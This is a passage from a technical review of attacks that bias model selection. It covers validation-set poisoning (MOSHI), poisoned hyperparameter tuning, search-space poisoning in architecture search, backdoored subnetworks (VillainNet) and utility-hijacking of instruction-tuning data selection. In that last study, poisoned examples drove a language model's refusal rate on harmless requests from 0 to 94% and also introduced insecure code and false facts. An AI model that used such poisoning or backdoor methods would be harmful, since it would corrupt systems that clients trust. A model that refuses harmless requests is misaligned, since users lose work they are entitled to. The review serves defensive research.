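| CIFAR-10, 6 sets of 7 | 100 / 83.3 | 33.3 / 50 | 50 / 33.3 | 50 / 50 |
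| Speech Commands, 1 set of 16 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 |
| Speech Commands, 2 sets of 8 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 50 | – | 0 / 0 |
| Speech Commands, 4 sets of 4 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 50 | – | 0 / 50 |

The headline rate of 75.42% is the plain average of these 66 percentages (arithmetic). It gives a single attack on the full MNIST list as much weight as 18 attacks on the small MNIST sets. Counting attempts instead gives a clearer view of where the attack works (also arithmetic):

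| Task | Clean loss | Latency | Simulated energy | Non-zero activations | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 17 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 48 of 72 (67%) |
| Speech Commands | 14 of 14 | 6 of 14 | – | 2 of 14 | 22 of 42 (52%) |

Overall, 83% of attempts succeeded, which is higher than the headline rate only because nearly two thirds of the attempts were on MNIST. On Speech Commands, attacks aimed at latency or activations succeeded in 8 of 28 attempts. Petrucci and colleagues acknowledge that the attack performed poorly on this dataset and suggest that their generator was ill-suited to sequences such as sound.

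The clean-loss results are the least informative, despite looking the most impressive, because a random pick also nearly always counts as a success on this metric. The attack succeeded in 81 of the 82 attempts, while random picks would succeed in about 73 on average (a calculated figure). The poison does better than a random pick, but by less than the many 100% success rates in the clean-loss column suggest.

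An attack can also count as a success when its effect is tiny. In the black-box attack on the latency of the full CIFAR-10 list, the chosen model took 1.001 times as long as the legitimate one. The table records this as 100% success, although a 0.1% difference is probably within timing error.

In two places, the paper's text reports more success than its tables show. The text gives perfect success in 22 of the 33 white-box cells and 23 of the 33 black-box cells, but the tables show 20 and 18. It also says that the attack on clean loss succeeded in every instance, whereas one of the six black-box attacks on the small CIFAR-10 sets failed. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result much, but the tables are the better source for citing figures.

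White-box attackers succeeded in 131 of 157 attempts, and black-box attackers in 129 of 157. Petrucci and colleagues conclude from this that the poison transfers well from stand-ins to the real candidates. They may be right, since the stand-ins were close copies. But the success rates would also be similar if the poison didn't depend on the details of the candidates and almost any strange input would have upset the ranking.

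### How much worse or costlier the chosen models were

Petrucci and colleagues also measure how much slower or costlier the hijacked winner is, which a success rate doesn't show. They divide its value for a property by the legitimate winner's, so a latency ratio of 2 means the hijacked winner takes twice as long. They publish the ratios only for attacks on the full lists with the whole validation set replaced. Each column below is a separate attack aimed at that column's property.

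| Task and attacker | Clean loss | Latency | Simulated energy | Non-zero activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box and black-box | 21.27 | 3.818 | 1.244 | 6.293 |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 1.120 | 0.769 | 1.009 | 1.027 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | 1.180 | 1.001 | 1.009 | 1.027 |
| Speech Commands, white-box | 4.136 | 0.797 | – | 0.629 |
| Speech Commands, black-box | 2.319 | 0.797 | – | 0.810 |

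On MNIST, the attacker got a model nearly four times as slow as the legitimate winner. On CIFAR-10, the white-box attacker wanted a slow model but got one 23% faster than the legitimate winner. On Speech Commands, both attackers got a model that was 20% faster.

The paper doesn't explain how its headline percentages were calculated, but all of them follow from this table if the MNIST row is counted twice in each average, once for each attacker.

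| Headline | Arithmetic that reproduces it | Same arithmetic without MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 83.33% increase in latency | Mean of six latency ratios: 1.833 | 0.841, a model 16% faster |
| 105.85% increase in energy | Mean of four energy ratios and six activation ratios: 2.059 | 0.919, a reduction of 8% |
| 88.30% decrease in generalisation | Mean of six loss ratios is 8.549, and 1 − 1/8.549 = 0.883 | 54% |

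The energy figure combines two measures that give very different results. In the body of the paper, Petrucci and colleagues report them separately, as 12.65% for simulated energy and 167.98% for the number of non-zero activations. On MNIST, the hijacked model had more than six times as many non-zero activations as the legitimate one but used only 24% more simulated energy. On CIFAR-10, the increase in simulated energy was just under 1%. The simulated figures are the relevant ones for an electricity bill. The words "up to" in the abstract are also wrong, because 105.85% is an average rather than a maximum.

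"Decrease in generalisation" is calculated from the ratio between two losses and does not measure lost accuracy. Neither paper reports any candidate's accuracy. If the loss ratios were treated the same way as latency, they would give an increase of 755% with MNIST and 119% without it.

Petrucci and colleagues see a strong correlation between the diversity of the candidates and the strength of the attack. This is plausible, since an attacker can't make a selection stage choose a slow model if there isn't one. However, comparing the three tasks provides only weak evidence for it, because they also differ in their data, type of network and generator. The success rates within each task are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts on the full list and 27 of 48 on the smallest sets, which supports the claim. On Speech Commands, it succeeded in 2 of 6 and 14 of 24, which counts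 against it.

### Whether the attack stays hidden

Petrucci and colleagues present stealth as one of the attack's main strengths. They argue that the selected model shows no evidence of tampering because it performs similarly to a legitimately selected one. In the 2026 version, Pajola and colleagues write that the attack had a "negligible impact on model classification performance", except when the attacker's goal was poor predictions.

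According to the 2025 paper, the MNIST attacks returned the same model for every hijack metric, so the model that the latency attack selected was also the one whose loss on clean data was 21 times the legitimate winner's. A client who bought this model as a digit recogniser would notice its poor performance as soon as they tried it on a clean test set.

A 21-fold rise in cross-entropy with no change in accuracy is hard to believe, although it is possible in principle if a few errors become extremely confident. If the legitimate model's loss was about 0.1, the hijacked model's was about 2.1. For errors on only 2% of the samples to produce that average, each would have to contribute a loss of more than 100, which means the model gave the correct digit a probability below $10^{-43}$.

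The CIFAR-10 attacks were much less conspicuous. Even when the attacker wanted poor predictions, the selected model's loss was only 12 to 18% above the legitimate winner's, which a client might put down to chance. But the attacks on latency and energy gained at most 3% on any measure. The published ratios therefore contain no example of the outcome that would worry a client most, a model that predicts about as well as the legitimate winner but is much slower or uses much more energy. Some of the MNIST subsets may have produced one, especially those in which all the candidates trained well, but the papers don't give the clean losses or latency ratios needed to tell.

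### Did a barely trained network win on MNIST?

Every MNIST attack led to the selection of the same model. This model may have been the candidate that ran slowest, used the most energy and predicted worst. A ten-layer network with wide layers would be slow at any learning rate, and an unsuitable learning rate would also make it a poor predictor. Or the poisoned data may have favoured this model regardless of the attacker's goal.

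In the second case, the winning model may have barely trained and given every digit a probability of about one tenth, whatever the image. Its cross-entropy loss would then be $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ on any data, clean or poisoned. Dividing 2.30 by the published ratio of 21.27 gives a loss of 0.108 for the legitimate winner, which is plausible for a simple network on MNIST. Such a failure is likely in this search space because the learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.05 and some of the networks were ten layers deep.

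A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has an advantage if the labels on the poisoned samples are unrelated to the images. A well-trained network that gives 0.95 to one digit and splits the remaining 0.05 among the other nine will then be right one time in ten. Its average loss will be about 4.7, twice that of the uniform guess. No prediction has a lower expected loss than the uniform guess when all ten labels are equally common and unrelated to the inputs. The selection rule would then favor the network that guesses uniformly, and the attacker wouldn't need a carefully trained generator.

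Petrucci and colleagues report that the poisoned samples bear little or no resemblance to the originals, so the samples seem to have been close to meaningless. Two other works suggest that ordinary digit recognisers respond to such inputs with unjustified confidence. In *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), a conventional MNIST network classified images of random noise, mostly with confidence between 0.9 and 1. *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (2020) reports that conventional networks generally assign a noise image to one of the digits with confidence above 0.9.

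*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) provides evidence on the other side, reporting that neural networks' predictions often drift towards a constant as the inputs move further from the training data. That constant tends to be the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for ten equally common digits is again a probability of one tenth each. If the well-trained candidates behaved this way on the poison, they would also have scored about 2.30, and the barely trained one would have had no clear advantage.

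The hypothesis doesn't require a dead network, in which every neuron in some layer outputs zero and nothing from the input reaches the next layer. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) puts the risk of starting out dead at about 1% for a network with ten layers of ten neurons. Applying the same bound to layers of 32 neurons, the narrowest in the MNIST list, gives a risk of roughly two in a billion. The hijacked model also had six times as many non-zero activations as the legitimate one, which is consistent with a large network that had learned little better than a dead one.

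The paper doesn't report the losses, so this remains a guess. If the legitimate winner's loss was 0.07 instead of 0.108, the hijacked model's was 1.49, which is poor but much better than guessing. The paper doesn't name the penalty function either. It is probably cross-entropy, because training the generator requires a smooth function, but Petrucci and colleagues also name accuracy as their performance measure. If the ratio refers to error rates, the hypothesis would still fit, since a hijacked model that always guessed would have an error rate of 90% and the legitimate winner would have a rate of 4.2%.

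A useful parallel comes from research that involved no attacker. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose a model in biology when the validation data differ from the data the model will be used on. In each of 20 repetitions on an enzyme dataset, they trained 48 networks and selected the one with the smallest activations. In all 20, that network had a lower squared error in use than the one selected by validation loss. This happened because the rule tended to pick collapsed networks. The typical pick had 99.8% of its neurons permanently at zero and gave almost the same answer for every enzyme.

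On that dataset, a near-constant prediction was hard to beat because none of the networks had learned anything that carried over to the new enzymes. In 18 of the 20 repetitions, no candidate that passed a check for collapse did better than predicting the average of the training data. The collapsed networks had ranked badly on validation data but well on the shifted data. Replacing a validation set with strange images could reverse a ranking in the same way, although Nagarsekar and colleagues used squared error rather than a classification loss.

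### What partial replacement adds

The experiments with smaller doses of poison offer a test of the hypothesis. A network that guesses has a loss of 2.30 on the genuine samples as well, where its rivals do very well. The fewer samples the attacker replaces, the more the poison has to hurt the rivals for the guesser to win. Take a rival with a clean loss of 0.108. To finish behind the guesser, it needs an average loss on the poisoned samples above these values (arithmetic):

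| Share of the validation set replaced | Loss the rival must exceed on poisoned samples |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 11.1 |
| 10% | 22.1 |

The confident network in the earlier example, with its loss of 4.7, would narrowly lose at 50%. For the guesser to win at 10%, the rival would have to give the correct label a typical probability of about one in four billion. Meaningless images are unlikely to cause that, so a win for the guesser at 10% would be evidence that the generator was effective.

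The published curves show the average effectiveness score at each of the five doses, but only for the subsets, not the full lists. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Petrucci and colleagues find no clear advantage in replacing the whole validation set, and conclude that a smaller share is enough. This is the best evidence in the paper that the attack could work in practice, because an attacker who replaces every sample is much easier to catch than one who replaces a tenth of them. The finding also counts against barely trained networks as the general explanation for the subset results. A subset with a suitable learning rate may not even contain such a network.

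The curves also suggest that white-box attacks are somewhat stronger on these two tasks. The success rates don't show this, because a small shift counts the same as a large one.

On Speech Commands the curves are erratic. The average score for non-zero activations is far below zero, even where some attempts succeeded. The scoring formula may partly explain this. If the legitimate winner takes 39 milliseconds and the slowest candidate takes 40, a switch to a model that takes 10 milliseconds scores $(10-39)/(40-39)=-29$. One such case would outweigh many successes in an average. A negative average shows that the attack sometimes backfired, but is a poor guide to how often.

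### Missing controls

Neither paper compares the HVAE with a simpler way of spoiling the validation set, such as the same quantity of random noise with random labels. If noise also made the slow MNIST model win, the generator would have contributed little, and an attacker would need neither the candidates nor stand-ins for them. The attack would then take fewer resources and be open to more attackers than Petrucci and colleagues claim, but the attacker couldn't choose its effect. If noise left the ranking unchanged or produced a different winner, the evidence that the generator matters would be much stronger.

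A second control, used by Nagarsekar and colleagues, is a candidate picked at random. For one protein dataset, it showed that choosing the model with the best validation loss barely helped. That model ranked new variants with a correlation of 0.320 to their true order, while a random pick averaged 0.312.

For MOSHI, a random pick could be a high baseline on latency as well as on clean loss. Suppose latency is proportional to depth and the legitimate winner in a set of ten MNIST networks has two layers. A random pick would be slower eight times out of ten and take 2.75 times as long on average. The published success rate of over 90% and ratio of 3.8 are better, but the improvement is smaller than it would be over no change at all. If the legitimate winner has eight layers, a random pick would be slower only two times out of ten, and the same results would be impressive. The winning models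 aren't named in the papers, so readers can't tell which case applies.

It would also help to know how often the winner changes when someone replaces the validation set with another clean sample, but the papers don't report this rate. Fregonara and colleagues found that two clean samples often favoured different settings, and some of those changes would lead to a slower model by chance.

All three controls would take little computing time, because the candidates already exist and ranking 180 small networks on a few thousand images is quick.

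### What the 2026 version keeps and drops

The peer-reviewed version by Pajola and colleagues is only six pages long and more restrained. It keeps the table of ratios, rounded to two decimal places, and one figure with the curves for partial replacement. It drops the tables of success rates and all the headline percentages, including the 75.42%. It also keeps the effectiveness score, the only metric it defines, though it still refers to "two novel metrics."

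The shorter paper also omits the remark that MNIST produced the same model for every metric, and adds the claim about negligible impact on classification. People who read only this version can't see that the two conflict. Lack of space may explain the cuts, and none of them is a retraction. The ratios are the figures to cite for the size of the effect, since they appear in both versions. Petrucci's thesis gives a success rate of "up to 98.6%" for attacks on energy use with MNIST and CIFAR-10, but that is a best case and isn't comparable with the later averages.

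Pajola and colleagues say their code is public and give a GitHub address for it. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

### What nobody has tested

Both papers cover only hold-out validation. Pajola and colleagues name cross-validation as future work, and its effect on the attack is hard to predict. Each poisoned sample would be used to train most of the models, so the models might learn to handle these samples, which would weaken the attack. The samples might also damage the models, which would turn the attack into ordinary data poisoning.

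The experiments also assume a list of candidates that is fixed before the attack starts. On a service that lets early validation results guide the search, poison could steer it towards architectures that need more compute and have a larger effect than on a fixed list. But it could equally send the search to settings that the attacker never modelled. The experiments don't test selection by accuracy or by the area under the ROC curve either, although these are the defaults on major services. The uniform guesser would fare differently under such rules. On meaningless inputs, its loss of 2.30 is lower than a confident network's, but both have an accuracy of 10%.

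All the candidates were image or sound classifiers that were small by current standards. Larger models would give an attacker more to gain, because a search space could contain candidates that differ a hundredfold in the computation they need to run. The attack itself would also need more computation, since the generator's training runs every candidate at every step. Petrucci and colleagues already found that the attack weakened as the data became more complex.

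Neither paper tests language models or tabular data, which is a large part of what AutoML services handle. The method is also harder to apply to text because the HVAE's training relies on small changes to a sample, which are possible for a pixel's brightness but not for a word. An attacker would need a different kind of generator or a search through possible wordings. A language model's running cost also depends on how much text it produces for each request, so the attacker would have to measure the hijack metric on the kind of requests the victim expects.

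## Biasing the choice through training data or the search space

MOSHI changes only the validation set, but a supplier may only be able to add training rows, and an insider may only be able to edit the search settings. Either can change which model is selected, even if the validation set is clean and the models are ranked correctly on it.

In the earlier example, A, B and C have validation losses of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. If poisoned training data raises the losses of A and B to 0.14 and leaves C's at 0.12, C wins. Removing from the search space the settings that produce A and B has the same result. The best loss is now 0.12 instead of 0.10, but the client won't notice the difference because it has never seen the lower figure.

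### Training data that changes the best hyperparameters

Early research on poisoned training data mostly held the victim's hyperparameters fixed. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) argued in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* that this is misleading, because a learner who tunes hyperparameters will pick different ones once the data is poisoned. They studied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Large weights let a model change its predictions sharply to fit a few odd samples, so the penalty limits how much a few poisoned samples can affect it. If the penalty is too strong, the model can't fit the genuine pattern either.

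With $w$ for the weights and $\lambda$ for the hyperparameter that sets the penalty, the problem has two levels:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\;L_{\text{val}}(w^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\left[L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\,w)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right]$$

On the lower level, shown on the right, training finds the best weights for the genuine data $D_{\text{tr}}$ plus the poison $D_p$, given $\lambda$. On the upper level, the learner chooses $\lambda$ to lower the validation loss, and the attacker chooses the poison to raise it. The attacker knows the model, the training data and the validation set, but can't alter the validation set, which the learner trusts.

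Solving this exactly is not feasible, so the researchers used gradients. They copied some training samples, gave the copies wrong labels and then adjusted the copies' input values step by step. At each step, they trained the model for a limited number of iterations and calculated how small changes to the poison and to $\lambda$ would affect the validation loss. They then moved the poison in the direction that raised the loss and $\lambda$ in the direction that lowered it. This method can stop at a local optimum, so a stronger attack may exist.

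The 2020 experiments were small, with 512 training samples, 171 validation samples and up to 85 poisoned samples (16.6%). In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) used 5,000 training images, replaced up to 1,750 of them (35%), and kept 500 or 1,000 trusted images for validation, depending on the dataset. All the tasks had two classes, such as telling a handwritten 0 from an 8.

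Learners with little or no regularisation did badly, as did learners that kept the $\lambda$ they had tuned on clean data. In the 2020 tests, a small neural network that distinguished dogs from fish reached 12% error under weak, fixed regularisation. Strong, fixed regularisation kept the error steady under attack but made the model worse without one. Tuning $\lambda$ on the trusted set gave the best compromise. The network's error then rose moderately and levelled off at about 10% poison.

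The tuned regularisation strength $\lambda$ rose with the amount of poison, and in the 2023 tests of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, it eventually levelled off. The poison changed which hyperparameter value was selected, but in a way that protected the learner. Strongly regularised models suffer least from the poison, so tuning on a clean validation set favours them.

The protection requires a trusted validation set (a later section covers how to get one). Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that cross-validation draws its validation folds from the same data as its training folds, so every split contains poisoned data. Azure cross-validates small files by default, so a client who gets a small file from an untrusted supplier has good reason to add a separate validation file from a trusted source.

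A larger trusted validation set is not always better. When the learner tuned $\lambda$ under attack, a smaller validation set gave a lower test error on two of the three datasets and a higher test error on the third. The attacker in these experiments can read the validation set, so a larger set also helps the attacker make poison that works on new data.

A client who discovers and removes poisoned data should tune the hyperparameters again, because a regularization penalty strong enough to resist the poison may be too strong for clean data. Conversely, a penalty tuned on clean data may be too weak if the next batch comes from an untrusted source.

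These attacks don't normally make the selected model slower, because the penalty changes the values of the weights but not the number of calculations. The attacker in these studies also wanted only a high error, not a particular $\lambda$, so the studies don't show how precisely poisoned training data can steer the choice.

### Filling the search space with useless operations

In neural architecture search, a program assembles networks from a set of building blocks called operations. Common operations for images are convolutions, which slide a small filter over the picture, and pooling, which replaces each small region with its highest or average value. The identity operation passes its input on unchanged.

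Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), a method from 2018, uses a small neural network called the controller to choose networks from the search space. For each layer, the controller draws an operation and the earlier layers to connect it to. ENAS alternates between training the weights of the networks drawn and adjusting the controller to make networks with high validation accuracy more likely. All the networks share one set of weights, so they don't each have to be trained from scratch, but each network's accuracy depends on how training the others has changed those weights.

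In *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021) attacked ENAS by adding useless operations to its search space. The attacker must be able to edit the search space but doesn't need to see any data. A single bad operation has little effect because the controller learns to avoid it, so they added many copies.

If a controller starts by drawing at random from six original operations and 300 useless copies, 98% of its draws are useless. In a twelve-layer network, the chance that no layer has an original operation is $(300/306)^{12}$, or 79%. The controller then has few good networks to learn from.

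Wu and colleagues searched for 300 passes through CIFAR-10 in each experiment. Without poison, the test error was 25.3%. Two of the additions had these effects on it:

| Added operation | 6 copies | 36 copies | 120 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 27.3% | 40.9% | 55.3% | 69.2% |
| Dropout that erases 90% of values | 34.7% | 50.6% | 73.7% | 82.1% |

Dropout normally erases a modest share of a layer's values at random during training to prevent memorisation, but at a rate of 90% it removes most of the information. A mixture of operations was more efficient than copies of one operation. Adding 80 operations of four kinds raised the error to 65.6%, close to the effect of adding 300 identity operations.

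The identity result complicates defense because Wu and colleagues list identity among the original operations. The attack only changed how often identity appeared in the search space. A check that every operation is legitimate would therefore miss the attack, but a check for duplicates would catch it.

In a follow-up, *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*, Saxena, Wu and Jain (2021) called the ratio of 50 bad operations to each good one unreasonable and reduced the additions to two. (The ratio implies six original operations, although both papers list five.) One was a dropout layer that erases everything. The other was a convolution whose filter points lie 50 pixels apart. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so all but the central point fall outside them. The test error rose to 90.0%.

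An error of 90% is no better than guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. Saxena and colleagues expected the total dropout to produce zeros or invalid numbers, and a numerical breakdown of the search would explain the result. But six copies of either operation alone gave errors of only about 38% and 43%, and Saxena and colleagues don't explain why using the two together raised the error so much more.

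These attacks are better suited to sabotage than to secretly changing which model is selected, since any client would notice a classifier that is wrong nine times out of ten. The error rates may also be a poor guide to how a finished product would perform. Even the clean search ended at 25.3% error, while networks from a later search method, retrained from scratch, make errors on less than 3% of the same images. The published settings suggest that Wu and colleagues measured networks still using the shared weights. Retraining the chosen network could reduce the damage, but it can't restore operations that the network lacks.

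Neither paper tried to make the selected model slower or more expensive to run. An attacker with the same access could delete the operations that need little compute and keep those that work well but need more. The model's accuracy and each remaining operation would look normal, so the client would have to compare the search space with an earlier version to find the change.

### Poisoned images and a more robust search

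In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked DARTS, a widely used search method from 2019. In their experiments, access to the training images was much less useful to the attacker than access to the search space.

DARTS doesn't draw one operation at a time. Each connection in its network computes all the operations and blends their results:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\,o(x)$$

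The numbers $\alpha_o$ set each operation's share. If a convolution, a skip connection (which passes its input straight on) and a pooling operation have values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. The search adjusts these values by gradient descent along with the network's weights. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest shares and retrains the resulting network from scratch, so an attacker can affect the result only by changing the order of the shares.

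Coalson and colleagues first ran DARTS in reverse, so that it maximised the loss, to find the worst network the attack could aim for. The resulting networks averaged 93.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Normal DARTS networks reached 97.20%, and networks picked at random from the search space reached 96.88%. The bad networks relied on pooling and had few or no convolutions.

They then made poisoned images whose gradients would reduce the shares of convolutions and increase those of everything else. The attack was clean-label, meaning the images kept their correct labels and changed too little for a person to notice. The attacker knew the search method and could alter 500, 2,500 or 5,000 images, up to 10% of the data. For comparison, the researchers added random noise to images and, separately, replaced correct labels with random wrong ones.

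After each poisoned search, they retrained the chosen network on clean data, so any loss of accuracy came from the architecture alone. The averages over five runs were:

| Poison | 1% of images | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, made with one model | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
| Clean-label, made with six models | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
| Random noise | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

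The carefully designed poison did no more damage than random label noise. Randomly mislabeling 5% of the images lowered the average accuracy of the networks the search found by one percentage point, which means about 36% more errors. This put them below the average for randomly picked networks, so the victim would have done better to pick a network at random. The worst network in this group had one convolution, and all its other connections were skip connections.

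Coalson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the clean-label attack failed. First, they had fitted the poison to particular copies of the DARTS network, and its effect probably didn't carry over well to the victim's copy. Second, even when 10% of the images were poisoned, there were nine clean images for every poisoned one, and the clean images pushed the search towards useful operations. Wrong labels work differently. They make the task more uncertain, and DARTS may then select skip connections because these add little error of their own.

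The search space offers another explanation. The search beat random picks by only 0.32 points, and even the worst networks were less than four points behind the best. When nearly every candidate is good, an attacker who changes which one is selected does little damage to accuracy. A search space with more bad candidates could be more vulnerable to the same poison.

The evidence covers one search method and one dataset, and Coalson and colleagues only conjecture that methods built on DARTS are equally robust. They also tested only accuracy. Their reversed search could include other objectives, such as expected latency, which would be closer to the aim of an attacker who wants the search to select a model that is expensive to run.

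The little evidence available suggests that crudely poisoning the training data favours simpler models. In one set of experiments it led to the selection of strong regularisation, and in the other it replaced convolutions with skip connections. Skip connections need almost no computation, so the second change would probably make the selected model faster. A bias towards simpler models helps an attacker who wants poor predictions but hinders one who wants to run up a high bill.

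### Search ranges that decide which method looks best

The choice of hyperparameter ranges can make a search favour one method, even when the data is clean and the operations are sensible. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls this hyperparameter deception, which can happen by accident or on purpose.

Their example compares optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, and its heavy-ball variant adds momentum from earlier steps. Adam also divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$, where $v$ tracks the recent size of that weight's gradients and $\epsilon$ is a constant that most users leave at its tiny default.

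Cooper and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 using the optimizers SGD, heavy ball and Adam. When they varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD and heavy ball were more accurate than Adam. When they also tuned Adam's $\epsilon$, all three performed about equally well. Significance tests don't resolve this disagreement, because each result is reliable for the ranges searched.

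The values of $\epsilon$ that helped were extreme, and for a later experiment the researchers settled on a range from $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$. At such values $\sqrt{v}$ is negligible, so Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number and behaves much like heavy ball. The wider range made Adam similar to a competing optimizer, so the tie is not very surprising. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what one wants to learn about Adam.

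The same trick can bias the choice of a model to deploy. Suppose model A reaches its loss of 0.10 only at a learning rate of 0.001, and has a loss of 0.13 at 0.01. Model B is similar, but model C does well at 0.01. A provider who prefers C can leave 0.001 out of the search range. C then ranks first, and a client who receives all the candidates and repeats the ranking will get the same result. Unlike a menu with 300 dropout layers, a range that starts at 0.01 looks like an ordinary judgement about which learning rates to try on a limited budget.

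To reason about the worst case, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can run searches with any permitted ranges and random seeds, delete the records it dislikes and present the rest. It has a limited amount of computing time, $t$, and can't control the random number generator itself. For a claim $p$, such as "SGD beats Adam", they call a procedure non-deceptive if

$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}p\;\wedge\;\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}\neg p\right)$$

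Here $\mathcal{B}p$ means that the observer concludes $p$, and $\Diamond_t$ means that the demon can bring this about within time $t$. The demon must not be able to lead the observer to either conclusion at will. The two comparisons of Adam fail this test. A conclusion that passes is consistent but not necessarily true.

Their defence uses random search, in which each trial draws its hyperparameters from a chosen distribution. The observer divides the trials into $R$ groups of $K$ and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is non-deceptive if

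$$R\ge\sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

where $\gamma$ limits how much the permitted distributions can differ. No setting may be more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one as under another. The square root favours the defender, since an attacker with 100 times the computing time forces only ten times as many groups.

The number of groups the defender needs grows exponentially with $\gamma$. Suppose a trial takes one unit of time, each group has ten trials and the attacker can run 1,000 trials. With $\gamma=0.1$, which allows a ratio of about 1.1, the defender needs 17 groups, or 170 trials. With $\gamma=1$, which allows a ratio of 2.7, the defender needs 1,485 groups, or 14,850 trials. If one permitted distribution leaves out a setting that another includes, $\gamma$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The defence therefore works only after the ranges have been agreed within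 narrow limits, and it does not protect against an attacker who controls them outright.

In practice, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version. They ran 200 trials for each optimiser, then drew 11 at random and took the majority's conclusion, repeating the draw 10,000 times. In about 79% of the draws, the majority found SGD no better than Adam, and in 83% it found heavy ball no better than Adam. An observer who requires 75% agreement would accept both conclusions, but one who requires 90% would accept neither. When the method gives no verdict, a researcher can stop, but a client still has to deploy a model and could reasonably choose the cheaper one.

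### Backdoored subnetworks and gamed data selection

Two more recent attacks target steps close to model selection. The first concerns SuperNets, large networks from which a device can extract many smaller ones, called subnetworks, without retraining. The system is designed to weigh accuracy against running time when choosing a subnetwork. For example, a car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly in a storm and a faster one in sunshine.

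*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in only a few of the subnetworks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular mark in the input, in this case a black square on a road sign. Limiting it to a few subnetworks is difficult because they share weights. When the researchers poisoned the whole SuperNet in the usual way, nearly every subnetwork acquired the backdoor, and a defender could have found it by testing any one of them. Training only the target subnetwork on the poisoned data still affected many others.

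Their solution measures how far each subnetwork is from the target, for example by the number of weights they share, and uses this measure during training to keep the backdoor out of distant subnetworks. The backdoor then worked about 99% of the time in the target. A SuperNet can contain up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks, and a defender had to test 66 on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks.

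In VillainNet, the attacker has to learn the rule the system uses to choose a subnetwork, and then puts the backdoor in a subnetwork that the rule will choose. The attack doesn't change the choice itself. Testing one candidate during selection therefore doesn't show that the others are safe, even when they share most of their weights. If the system chooses again at run time, testing the subnetwork it chose at delivery isn't enough either.

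The second attack targets the selection of training data. Developers of language models often buy or collect more examples than they can use, and a program called a selector scores them and keeps the best. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supplier can exploit this by generating several harmful examples for each instruction, scoring them with a copy of the selector and submitting the one with the highest score.

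To measure how much selection favors poisoned examples, Ren and colleagues divide the poison's share of the selected data by its share of the original pool. For examples that teach a model to refuse harmless requests, choosing the best-scoring versions raised this ratio from 1.21 to 6.07 with one selector. Poison made up 9 to 10% of the pool, so it must have filled more than half of the selected set. The trained model's refusal rate rose from 0 to 94%, while its score on a general capability test fell only from 73.2 to 73.0.

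A different selector kept the refusal poison at or slightly below its original share, but increased the share of insecure code examples by a factor of 6.67. The selector that was vulnerable to the refusal poison rejected all of the insecure code. Switching selectors is therefore not a general solution. A stronger scoring model made the problem worse in another test, where the ratio for false facts rose from 2.84 to 7.04 as the model grew.

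The proposed defence ranks every example with two dissimilar selectors and judges it by the worse of its two ranks. This reduced the ratio for insecure code from 6.67 to 0 and for false facts from 3.59 to 0.67. The defence remained effective when the attacker took both selectors into account in choosing among existing examples, but Ren and colleagues did not test an attacker who generates new examples that both selectors would rank highly.

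This attack doesn't favour one candidate model over another, because all the candidates would normally train on the same selected data. A later ranking by general capability would probably not reject damaged models, since their scores look normal. To avoid selecting one, a client has to measure the harmful behaviour directly or control the data before training.

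## Biasing the choice when votes, automated judges or routers make it

Many companies choose among language models that other companies host instead of training their own candidates. They often compare the models using a public ranking based on users' votes or a language model that grades the answers. Others use a router, a program that picks a model for each query. An attacker can bias all of these as MOSHI does, by corrupting the evidence behind the choice without changing the models. The attacker also needs less access, since anyone can vote in a public ranking or send a query to a router, while MOSHI requires write access to someone's validation data.

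### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public ranking is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn all the votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that A wins a vote against B is

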